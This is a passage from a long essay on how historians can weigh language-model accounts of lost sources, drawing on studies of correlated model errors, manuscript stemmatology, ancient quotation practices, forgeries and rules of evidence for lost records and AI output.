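If no records survive, researchers can try to infer the training data from the model's weights. So far, they have recovered its general character but not its text. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of a model's training data that came from each of several domains. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and creates artificial checkpoints between the two to approximate the course of training. The estimated shares were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, two older language models. Even an exact estimate of the share of news articles would not reveal what any of the articles said.

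*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches a large public collection for documents that, together, would move a base model's weights towards those of its fine-tuned version. This method also needs both models.

The test used a model trained to sort news stories into four categories. A new model trained on the selected texts was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real training data. But the selected texts were Wikipedia passages, not the original news stories. Their measured distance from the real data was 1.07, barely less than the 1.11 for random texts.

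The researchers selected existing texts because generating new ones is much harder. With images, a program can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the result fits the weights better. Words don't allow such small adjustments, since no word lies halfway between "March" and "April". A method that selects from public documents can't return a newspaper article that no longer exists, though it might find another article that would have had a similar effect on the model.

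## Is agreement between models corroboration?

A historian who can't trace a model's claim to a document may ask other models. Their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose three models all answer that a lost weekly newspaper reported a mill's closure in March 1931. Their agreement could be as weak as that of three people, two of whom heard the story from the third.

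Say the historian puts the claim at 40% after hearing from the first model, which is odds of 2 to 3. Two more models then give the same date, and each would do so 80% of the time if the claim were true. The result depends on how often each would repeat the date if it were wrong. If that happens 3% of the time, the odds become

2/3 × (0.80 / 0.03)² = 474

or a probability of 99.8%. If it happens half the time, they become

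2/3 × (0.80 / 0.50)² = 1.7

or only 63%. Both calculations assume that the two new models are independent of each other. If one is a lightly modified copy of the other, it adds nothing, and the results fall to 95% and 52%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. This is partly because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but a historian who took the agreement as corroboration would still be misled.

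These rates could easily produce the worse of the two results above. If the second model is wrong on 80% of the questions the first gets wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first model's, it repeats the first model's mistakes 48% of the time. The rate should usually be lower for an open question about a date, because it has many more possible wrong answers.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the matching rate by only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. More accurate models matched more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend even among models from different developers. In Kim and colleagues' most extreme case, a Google model and a model from the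 company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps explain why a different company makes so little difference. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims put to them, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

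share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. When the researchers read the models' judgments with one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. A correlation of 0.36 would raise the share of false claims that both models accept to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 would raise it to 8.2%. Halving both error rates would help far more than using models from different families, lowering the share from 9.8% to 4.2% even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. A historian may therefore do better to choose a more accurate second model than one from a different company.

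Gorbett and colleagues can also prove, without knowing the truth, that two models share an error. A historian could ask each model separately whether the mill closed before 1931, and whether it closed in 1931 or later. If both models say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look just like correct ones.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

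effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine models were therefore worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of models with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent models of the same accuracy. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

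Models also agree about invented things, which none of them could remember. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models make up concepts in subjects such as physics and law, and write multiple-choice questions about them. Each model then answered the questions in a new session, and 54% of the time they chose the option marked as correct by the model that wrote the question, against 25% by chance. If that model had first written a paragraph about the concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering model never received the paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. The "correct" option was often the longest, but this explained only part of the models' success.

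### Why models share errors

Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, so several models may have learned a wrong date from one local history. Some developers also use distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, which can pass on the existing model's mistakes. A mistake can also spread if someone publishes a chatbot's invented date on a website and another developer's crawler collects the page.

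The experiment with invented concepts is consistent with this last explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that models from before ChatGPT could not guess the marked answers well, even one with 20 billion parameters. Small recent models could, including versions without chat training. ChatGPT text in the newer training data might explain the difference, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways.

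Models can also make the same guess with no common source. If a model has only the information that a mill closed during the Depression, 1931 is a natural year to pick. Matching guesses can be hard to distinguish from copying. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined names that models had invented for software packages. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different names, and 344 of these came from both models. The study could not determine whether the overlap came from shared training data or similar naming habits. Two Claude models from the same company had proportionally much less overlap.

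### Testing whether one model descends from another

Developers often build a model by fine-tuning an existing one, and may not say so. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this, which relies on a text's trace fading as training continues. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) illustrates the fading with a text that a researcher inserted into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The model's loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. A finished model should therefore give slightly higher log-probabilities to the texts it trained on last.

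Suppose the developer of model A suspects that model B is a modified copy. The developer takes a random sample of A's training texts and measures the log-probability that B gives to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these log-probabilities and the order in which A trained on the texts. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not give systematically higher log-probabilities to A's later texts, and the correlation should be close to zero. Using an unrelated reference model, as some membership tests do, reduces the noise.

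Even for real descendants, the correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so detecting it takes a large sample of texts. With a million texts, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.003, so 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model producing so strong a correlation was at most about one in 100 million. The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. One popular Pythia model was documented as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its log-probabilities matched the order of the original dataset.

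Few historians could run this test, because most developers keep their training order private. The test also can't establish that two models learned a claim from different sources. Two models trained separately on the same texts in different orders will appear unrelated, even if both learned the same wrong date from the same page.

Comparing the models' outputs is easier but can't establish whether one model was derived from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models' outputs had a similarity of 0.80, while one of the models had a similarity of only 0.77 to a model fine-tuned from it. But similarity matters more to a historian than descent, because shared errors weaken corroboration whatever their cause.

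### How editors count manuscripts

Editors of ancient texts have a long-established method for dealing with manuscripts that depend on one another. The author's original is usually lost, and the surviving handwritten copies disagree. Editors try to work out which manuscripts were copied from which, and draw a family tree called a stemma. It would be a mistake to choose the version found in most manuscripts, because scribes may have made many copies of a bad manuscript and few of a good one.

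In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), Paolo Chiesa explains that shared errors reveal a common ancestor and shared correct readings do not, since any number of scribes can copy a sentence accurately. For example, two of the three main manuscripts of Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius have the senseless *actibus* where the third has the correct *ac talibus*, so both must descend from an earlier copy with that mistake. The same two also have the common word *nimium* in place of the rare *mimum*, but this proves nothing on its own because two scribes could easily have made the same substitution. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* adds that a useful error must also be hard to correct, or a later scribe may have removed it.

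Once editors know which manuscripts were copied from which, they can weigh them properly. They disregard a copy of a surviving manuscript, because anything new in it came from the scribe. If three manuscripts descend from one lost copy and a fourth does not, the three together count the same as the fourth. By this rule, agreement from a model distilled from another would add little or no support for the first model's answer.

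A manuscript can show directly where its text came from. *Who Bears the Burden of Proof?* (Castaldi, 2025) describes a scribe who left some words out of a life of Gregory the Great, added them at the foot of the page, and marked the wrong place to insert them. Another manuscript has the words in its main text at that same wrong place. Such evidence is rare, so Paul Maas, who wrote the classic account of the method, placed the burden of proof on whoever denies that one manuscript depends on another. They must find an error in the supposed source that the later scribe could not have corrected by guesswork.

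A historian could reasonably adopt Maas's rule and assume that two models share their sources until there is evidence that they don't. That evidence is harder to get for models than for manuscripts. Even if one model gets an obscure date wrong and another gets it right, both may still have trained on the same page, with only one retaining the date.

The method also works badly when a scribe combined several manuscripts, a practice editors call contamination. Such a scribe could use each manuscript to correct the others, removing the errors that would have revealed the sources. Maas thought contamination had no remedy. Since every large model combines millions of documents, nobody could draw a reliable family tree of the information in models.

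Still, editors can reconstruct a lost manuscript by comparing its surviving descendants, even though these aren't fully independent of each other. If two models trained separately on the only web copy of the weekly, their agreement on an unusual sentence would likewise be good evidence of what that copy said. It would not be further evidence that the mill closed, because both models would depend on the same report. And if their common source was a local history that misquoted the weekly, they would agree on the misquotation.

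### When agreement counts

Agreement between models is strongest as evidence when it concerns details that would be hard to guess. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and searched for them in three databases. Real publications matched 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two models gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. The 16.5% is probably too low, since many of the unmatched titles were slightly garbled versions of real ones. But the difference is large, presumably because two models seldom invent the same long title.

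Different models can more easily invent the same name when it is short. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of invented software modules came from more than one model. A newspaper's name is more like a module's name than like a paper's title, so several models could easily invent the same *Gazette* for a small town.

Models are also more likely to agree about famous works. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models from different companies overlap in the papers they favour almost as much as models from the same company do. If only one model mentions an obscure pamphlet, the others' failure to mention it is weak evidence that the pamphlet never existed.

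The same principle may explain why studies of agreement reach such different conclusions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was the best way to choose among 12 candidate answers to hard problems, short of already knowing the solution. One of its tests was AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that get a problem wrong can give many different answers. Models that get a yes-or-no question about a mill wrong will all give the same answer.

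A historian should ask each model for details that the question doesn't suggest. It means little if two models both say the mill closed during the Depression, but much more if both say that the report appeared on page 3 of the 13 March issue and that 212 people lost their jobs. Agreement on an unrounded number like 212 is better evidence than agreement on 200, which both models might guess.

The historian can estimate how often the models repeat each other's mistakes by asking both about similar newspapers that survive. Suppose the first model gives 60 wrong answers and the second repeats six of them, or 10%. If the second also confirms true claims 80% of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 8 (80% divided by 10%), which raises the probability that the claim is true from the original 40% to 84%.

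Agreement is also stronger evidence if the developers have documented their training data and the two collections don't overlap. Few pairs of large models are likely to meet this condition, since so many developers use the same web crawls. Even separate collections can each contain a reprint of the same news agency report. If both collections are open, the historian can search them directly.

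## How do historians judge quotations from works that have perished?

Most ancient Greek histories disappeared more than a thousand years ago, but historians still use them through later authors who quoted or summarised them. *Fragmentary Texts and Print Culture* cites Hermann Strasburger's estimate that only about 2.5% of ancient Greek historical writing survives. We have the names of hundreds of historians from the two centuries between Xenophon and Polybius but none of their works, as Hau (2021) points out in *The Fragments of Polybius Compared with Those of the ‘Tragic’ Historians Duris*. Scholars have therefore had to work out how far to trust a quotation they can't compare with the original.

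### What a fragment is

Scholars call a surviving passage from a lost work a fragment. The word fits a scrap of papyrus broken off the original, but most fragments are only what a later author chose to write down. P. A. Brunt's *On Historical Fragments and Epitomes* (1980) was the first systematic account of the problems this causes. Brunt warned that collections of fragments are full of allusions, paraphrases and summaries, often "very inadequate mirrors of what the lost historians actually wrote".

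Guido Schepens introduced the term "cover text" in 1997 for the surviving work that contains a fragment of a lost one. In a passage that *Fragmentary Texts and the Digital Revolution* quotes, he explains that "cover" can mean protect, conceal or enclose, and that later authors may do all three. They protect a passage by preserving it. They conceal it by rewriting it, so that a reader can't recover the original wording or tell where a paraphrase begins. They also enclose it in a new context, which may change its meaning.

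Ancient authors had no quotation marks, so modern editors have to decide where each fragment starts and stops. Baron (2011), in *The Delimitation of Fragments in Jacoby's FGrHist*, describes a mistake with large consequences. Felix Jacoby's standard collection of fragments includes a few words describing the historian Duris of Samos and his brother as pupils of the philosopher Theophrastus, a student of Aristotle. Jacoby took the words from a sentence about a third man, Hippolochus, whom he left out. The manuscript has the singular "pupil", which fits Hippolochus, but an editor in the early nineteenth century had changed it to the plural. No other ancient text directly connects Duris with Theophrastus, yet scholars used the connection to support a theory that Duris belonged to a school of "tragic" historians, who supposedly cared more about drama than accuracy.

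### Checking Athenaeus against the originals

The best-studied cover text is the *Deipnosophists*, or "dinner-table scholars", which Athenaeus of Naucratis wrote around 200 CE. Its characters are guests at a banquet who quote books to one another on fish, wine, cups, flatterers and luxury. Rougier-Blanc (2010), in *Dominique LENFANT (éd.), Athénée et les fragments d’historiens*, puts the number of works they cite at nearly 2,500, most now lost. Two modern indexes of the authors cited have 809 and 897 entries, according to *Digital Athenaeus*. The first two books of the *Deipnosophists* and part of the third survive only in an abridgement.

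Athenaeus also quotes books that still exist, so scholars can learn his habits by comparing his quotations with the originals. He is most accurate with Homer. Of about 200 references, three-quarters reproduce the text exactly and another 20 come close. The rest include altered words, lines run together and verses that are not in Homer's poems.

Even an exact quotation can mislead. Athenaeus quotes two lines of the *Odyssey* to show that kings love getting drunk. The lines describe Agamemnon and his companions lying around the wine bowl and the tables, but in the poem they are lying there because they have just been murdered.

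With prose, it is often unclear which words come from the source. Athenaeus cites Herodotus on Smindyrides, a rich man from the Greek city of Sybaris in Italy who sailed to court a tyrant's daughter. Athenaeus copies Herodotus's sentence almost word for word, adds that a thousand cooks and fowlers went along, which Herodotus does not say, and then mentions that the historian Timaeus also wrote about Smindyrides. *The Tryphê of the Sybarites* (Gorman and Gorman, 2007) repeats Christopher Pelling's observation that if Herodotus's work had been lost, scholars would surely have attributed the cooks and fowlers to him. They may come from Timaeus, whose history is lost, or from Athenaeus's general knowledge.

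Athenaeus also misreports what his sources meant. He cites Herodotus as saying that King Cleomenes of Sparta cut himself to death because of drunkenness. Herodotus does describe the suicide, but he rejects the Spartans' story that strong wine had driven Cleomenes mad.

Hau made the same comparison for Polybius. Athenaeus refers to Polybius in 36 passages, but only nine correspond to parts of the *Histories* that survive independently. In those nine, Athenaeus's quotations are mostly accurate, though he leaves out some sentences. His paraphrases are shorter and simpler than the originals, and he gives one wrong book number. He also omits the word "almost" from Polybius's statement that the courtier Heracleides was almost the main cause of a kingdom's ruin.

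In one paraphrase, Athenaeus also moves a fact from one speaker to another. Polybius says that young Romans were paying 300 drachmas for a jar of pickled fish, and that this annoyed Cato the Elder. Polybius then reports Cato's complaint that pretty boys cost more than fields, and jars of fish more than ploughmen. In Athenaeus's version, Cato himself mentions the 300 drachmas. Every part of Athenaeus's sentence comes from Polybius, but a historian who relied on it would wrongly attribute the price to Cato.

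Hau found no serious distortion in the nine passages, which is mildly reassuring, but nine is a small sample. If Athenaeus seriously distorted one passage in five, a random sample of nine would contain no distorted passages 13% of the time (0.8⁹).

### Telling a quotation from a paraphrase

Athenaeus's phrasing usually indicates whether he is quoting. When he paraphrases Polybius, he tends to write "as Polybius records" or "Polybius says that". When he quotes, he puts "he says" in the middle of the quoted words or announces that Polybius "writes as follows". Dominique Lenfant had found this pattern earlier in Athenaeus's references to Herodotus, and Olson (2018), in *Athenaeus' "Fragments" of Non-Fragmentary Prose Authors and their Implications*, found it for Xenophon and Plato. It presumably holds for the lost prose authors too, so a historian can give more weight to the wording of passages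 that Athenaeus introduces as quotations.

But Olson warns against relying too much on this pattern. Some passages that look like quotations are badly damaged or slanted in ways nobody could have detected without the originals. A small edit or a scribe's slip can also change what a sentence appears to mean. The pattern makes a quotation more credible but doesn't verify it.

A phrase repeated in quotations from different writers can also reveal that the words are the quoter's own. In six passages that he attributes to Timaeus, Phylarchus, Polybius and perhaps Aristotle, Athenaeus has someone "run aground" on luxury. Outside such quotations, Gorman and Gorman found no secure example of the phrase from before the Common Era, so it is probably Athenaeus's. Historians had used his quotations as evidence that earlier Greek writers blamed luxury for the fall of Sybaris, but Gorman and Gorman conclude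 that this explanation is late and has little historical value.

A historian could try the same check on a model by asking it to quote reports from a dozen newspapers. If the same unusual phrase turns up in several of the quotations, it may well come from the model. Newspapers share clichés too, so the historian should first see whether the phrase appears in surviving papers.

### Why was this passage chosen?

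Of the 36 Polybius passages in Athenaeus, 14 concern luxury and seven concern drinking. Someone who had only the passages in Athenaeus would take Polybius for a writer of gossip, but his *Histories* are mostly about politics and war. The fragments of Duris and Phylarchus in Athenaeus cover much the same subjects, and they helped give both historians a reputation for frivolity. Hau argues that this reputation may owe much to Athenaeus's interests.

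Fragments may still reveal something about a lost work as a whole. Athenaeus looked for the same kinds of material in every historian, so differences in what he found may reflect differences between their works. He took ten pithy sayings in direct speech from Phylarchus and only two from Polybius, which suggests to Hau that Phylarchus's history contained more quotable dialogue. He also found stories about friendship between animals and humans in Duris and Phylarchus but not in Polybius, and the surviving parts of Polybius don't contain any either.

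Authors also quote passages to attack them. Schepens notes that ancient historians usually borrowed from their predecessors without naming them, and named them mainly to disagree or to show that they knew better. The named fragments may therefore include too many of a lost historian's mistakes and oddities. The biographer Plutarch criticises Duris in three of the 13 passages where he cites him, and Polybius in none of the 17 where he cites him.

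Plutarch is harder to assess than Athenaeus because his habits vary more. Only five of his 17 references to Polybius can be compared with independently surviving text. One gives a fair impression of what Polybius wrote. Another reduces a detailed list of troops, 28,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry, to "30,000". In a third, Plutarch credits Polybius with saying that the statesman Aratus distrusted King Cleomenes III's daring temper, but Polybius's surviving account of the episode doesn't mention this. Hau sees no way to tell which of these Plutarch is doing when the original is lost.

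### Authorities who never existed

Athenaeus and Plutarch drew on real books, but the *Historia Augusta*, a collection of lives of Roman emperors and usurpers from 117 to 285 CE, often did not. It is presented as the work of six authors writing around 300. Scholars now think nearly all of the roughly 150 letters, speeches and decrees it quotes are invented. It places one decree, signed by the emperor Tacitus, in an ivory book in the sixth cabinet of the Ulpian Library in Rome, a detail much like the reference numbers Gemini gave for Francis Beaton's will.

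Hermann Dessau showed in 1889 that the *Historia Augusta* contains things its supposed authors could not have known. The life of Septimius Severus addresses the emperor Diocletian, who abdicated in 305, but part of it closely follows a history that Aurelius Victor wrote around 360. Dessau concluded that one person had written all the lives in the late fourth century. Most scholars now accept a single author and a date around then or slightly later.

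Later scholars, especially Ronald Syme, showed that many of the collection's authorities were also invented. It cites a biographer called Junius Cordus for the claim that Clodius Albinus, a rival of Severus, could eat 500 figs and 400 oysters. No other ancient source mentions Cordus, and the exact figures don't make the claim more credible, because they are easy to invent.

The fabrications in the *Historia Augusta* are concentrated in the lives of usurpers and later emperors, for which the author had less source material. The lives of the major second-century emperors contain a lot of reliable information, because he had good sources for them. Checking only the life of Hadrian would therefore make the whole work look far more trustworthy than it is. Testing a model only on famous newspapers could be misleading in the same way.

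Annius of Viterbo, an Italian friar, went further and forged whole books. In 1498 he published a collection of supposedly rediscovered ancient texts with his own commentary. The most influential was a history attributed to Berossus, a Babylonian priest of the early third century BCE whose real work survives only in fragments. Annius said he had received it from an Armenian friar. The forged history describes Noah's arrival in Italy and lists early kings of Spain and Gaul. Other texts in the collection agreed with it, but this was not evidence that it was genuine, because Annius had forged those too.

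Some scholars were suspicious almost immediately, and the genuine fragments gave them a way to test the text. The first-century historian Josephus reports that Berossus criticised the Greeks for believing that Queen Semiramis had founded Babylon, but Annius's Berossus says she turned it from a small town into a great city and could almost be called its builder. Gaspar Barreiros, a Portuguese scholar, published a treatise against the forgery in the 1560s. Joseph Scaliger later printed the real fragments together, so other readers could compare them with the forgery more easily.

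Agreement with Josephus would not have proved Annius's text genuine, because Annius had read Josephus too. Similarly, suppose a letter quotes a sentence from a lost newspaper article. If a model's account of the article contradicts the quotation, that is strong evidence against the account, but a match may only mean that the model trained on the letter.

### When the lost book turns up

Sometimes a find allows scholars to check a quotation centuries after someone made it. They knew Aristotle's *Constitution of the Athenians* only from later authors until papyri containing most of the text came to light in Egypt in the nineteenth century. (Some scholars think one of Aristotle's students wrote it.)

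Plutarch, citing Aristotle, named Aristodicus of Tanagra as the man who assassinated the Athenian reformer Ephialtes around 461 BCE. The papyrus of Aristotle's text that Frederic Kenyon published in 1891, now in the British Library, gives the same name. It confirmed Plutarch's citation about 1,800 years after he wrote it.

The papyrus also shows that Aristotle's account of Ephialtes's reforms gives a large part to Themistocles, who had probably left Athens years earlier. Plutarch had no reason to mention this when he cited Aristotle for the killer's name, because he was defending the statesman Pericles, whom another writer had accused of the murder. Historians who had only Plutarch's citation might have trusted Aristotle's version of these events more than it deserves.

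The citation was a fair test because Plutarch made it long before anyone could have copied the answer from the papyrus. A historian who wants to test a model this way should save its answers now, with the exact prompts, the date and the model version. Once someone finds a copy of the newspaper and puts it online, later models may be trained on it.

### Is a model like Athenaeus?

Like a cover text, a model's answer about a lost newspaper may preserve something real, but it doesn't show where the newspaper's words end and the model's begin. The user's question also shapes the answer, much as the dinner conversation in Athenaeus shapes his use of quotations. If a historian asks for evidence that a mill owner treated workers cruelly, the model will probably offer reports of cruelty and may distort a neutral report to fit. Asking first what the newspaper printed about the mill would be safer.

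The rule about separating quotation from paraphrase is harder to apply to a language model. Athenaeus's "he says" is informative because he used it consistently and scholars have checked it against surviving books. A model asked for a quotation will often supply quotation marks whether or not it has memorized the words. The way it quotes can also change with the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting and the model version. Scribes introduced errors into Athenaeus's text, but scholars who disagree about a passage can look at the same manuscript.

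It is also easier to work out what Athenaeus could have read. He wrote around 200 CE, so nothing later can have influenced him. He often names the author, the work and even the book number. The host of his banquet, a wealthy Roman called Larensius, owned a large collection of books, which *Libraries and Bibliophiles* describes as essential to the work. Athenaeus took some quotations from other people's compilations, and he switches between sources without warning, but scholars can often suggest which one or two books he used for a passage. A model's answer about the weekly, by contrast, might combine the article itself with a local history, a novel set in the town and hundreds of reports about other mills.

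A model has one advantage over Athenaeus: historians can test it on many more quotations. Hau could check only nine of Athenaeus's Polybius passages, and it is impossible to get more from him. With a model, a historian can request thousands of quotations from newspapers that survive and compare them with the originals.

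## How do archives and courts deal with a lost record?

Unlike historians, who can leave a doubtful quotation unresolved, courts often have to reach a decision, because someone's right to land or money may depend on a document that has burned. Lawyers and archivists have therefore worked out rules for testing documents and for deciding what can stand in for a lost one.

### Testing a document by its form

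In the ancient world, people generally accepted a document as authentic if a temple, public office or archive had kept it. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) describes how this encouraged people to deposit forgeries in record offices. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's law code introduced some practical tests of authenticity, but only for documents of the time.

Renaissance scholars began to test older documents too. In the fifteenth century, Lorenzo Valla proved that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant to the pope, was a forgery, partly by showing that its Latin belonged to a later period. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published rules for judging old parchments and condemned a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I. This cast doubt on most of the early royal charters at the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk,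 replied in 1681 with a treatise that examined about 200 documents and founded diplomatics, the study of whether a document is what it claims to be. (The name comes from "diploma", a formal official document.)

Mabillon compared the documents' material, ink, script, language, set phrases, signatures and seals. A charter supposedly issued by a royal office should look like other charters from that office and period. This method works less well on a language model's version of a newspaper report from 1931, because models are very good at imitating the style of a period and their output has no ink or paper to examine.

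### Authentic but false

In *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti distinguishes a record's authenticity from its reliability. A record is authentic if it is the document it is said to be and nobody has tampered with it since its completion. It is reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, which depends on how complete its form is and how strictly its makers controlled its creation.

Archivists judge a record's authenticity partly by its provenance, meaning where it came from and who has owned it. A chain of custody documents everyone who has held the record, so a gap shows when someone could have altered or replaced the record.

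If the proper official issues a birth certificate with the wrong date, the certificate is authentic but false. Conversely, when medieval charters burned, their owners often wrote new ones with the same contents, because nobody would recognise their rights without a document. The replacements had counterfeit signatures and seals, but their information could be true. A copy can even be more reliable than its original. Officials in Roman towns transcribed private agreements into public registers, and Duranti considers this procedure a strong guarantee of the copies.

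Sealing a record doesn't make it more reliable. In Duranti's example, the time stamp on an electronic message may prove that nobody has changed the message, but not that its contents are true. Similarly, a saved transcript of a model's answer can be an authentic record of what the model produced on a certain day and still be wrong about the newspaper. The historian can document the chain of custody from the model onwards, but not from the newspaper to the model, because training leaves no record of what happened to each text.

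### Proving the contents of a lost original

US federal courts normally require the original to prove a document's contents. Rule 1004 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)*) allows other evidence if all the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith. A developer that deleted its training data to keep it out of court therefore couldn't use this exception to prove what the data had contained, but its opponents could.

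According to North Dakota Courts, which apply a state version of the rule, a party usually proves a loss by showing that a search failed. Destroying the original by mistake or in the ordinary course of business does not rule out other evidence. But a historian would also expect a search to fail if a model had invented the source. In a jury trial, the jury decides under Rule 1008 whether the document ever existed and whether the other evidence accurately reflects its contents.

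Once a party satisfies Rule 1004, the rule doesn't rank the other kinds of evidence of a record's contents. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 1004 Commentary* quotes the federal drafters' note that the rule "recognizes no 'degrees' of secondary evidence". In a 1998 case cited in *Chapter 30 "Best Evidence" Rule*, a federal appeals court accepted an agent's oral testimony in place of a destroyed tape because there was no evidence of bad faith. Rule 1004 alone therefore probably wouldn't exclude a model's account of a lost newspaper, though other rules might.

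One obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. A newspaper report would be hearsay if a party used it to prove that a mill had closed. The ancient-documents rule used to make an exception for any authentic document at least 20 years old. Since 1 December 2017, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it has covered only documents prepared before 1 January 1998.

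U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* attributes the change to a fear that the exception would let in vast amounts of unreliable electronic information, because it required no proof of reliability. A new scan of an old document keeps the old document's date, but the exception doesn't cover statements added after the cutoff. A scan of the 1931 newspaper could therefore qualify. A model's version might mix sentences from 1931 and 2026, with nothing to show which are which.

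### Proposed rules for AI evidence

A federal committee has spent more than three years considering whether AI output needs its own evidence rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft of the proposed Rule 707. The rule would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests.

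Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether its output is reproducible. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find it unreliable, unless validation studies show a low error rate. A historian asking a commercial chatbot about an obscure newspaper would struggle to meet these conditions.

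However, Rule 707 might not cover a model's account of what a newspaper said, even though nobody can cross-examine the model as they could a person. A person who repeats what they once read in a newspaper is giving ordinary testimony, not an expert opinion, and the same might be true of the model's account.

No version of the rule has taken effect. The committee published the first draft for comment in August 2025, revised it in May 2026 and decided to consult technology experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years away. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI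 Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Ontario, Canada, is preparing broader rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence of reliability. If a party failed to disclose that AI had generated its evidence, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible. The committee behind the rules expected revised text in November.

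Prompts were a difficult point, because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity, or *lack* of productivity, with that of colleagues. The second wording would bias the answer. Under the draft, a party could keep its prompts private, but the judge could then refuse to admit the output.

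### Rebuilding a burned archive

The Public Record Office of Ireland burned on 30 June 1922, at the start of the Irish Civil War. Herbert Wood, who worked there, had published a guide to its contents in 1919. Crooks, Reid and Wallace recall in *The Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland* that someone once called the guide the most depressing book in Irish history. It is useful because it shows that a particular record existed even if no copy survives.

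The Virtual Record Treasury, led by Trinity College Dublin, collects copies and transcripts of the burned records from other institutions. It opened in 2022 with 150,000 records and 50 million words, according to the Government of Ireland. Irish Heritage News' *175,000 historical records released online on 103rd anniversary of Public Record Office* reports that by 2025 the Treasury had over 350,000 records and 250 million words, with contributions from 75 institutions.

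The Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland project keeps each lost record separate from its replacement. *Beyond 2022* (Brown, 2018) gives the example of a rule book of Dublin's French Protestant church from 1694–5, which is listed in Wood's guide, and a related manuscript in Marsh's Library, also in Dublin. The project gives the lost book and the manuscript separate identifiers and links them. Icons on its website show whether the burned archive once held a record and whether the project has linked that record to a replacement. The project judges a replacement's quality partly by how close it is to the original.

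Some replacements are fragmentary. Most of the original returns from a 1766 religious census burned, so the project has gathered the partial transcripts that survive in other archives. It also warns users that searches rely on a computer-generated transcription and may miss unusual spellings or difficult handwriting. Readers who doubt the transcription can check it against the image of the manuscript, but they have no earlier copy against which to check a model's answer.

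### Rebuilding websites from caches

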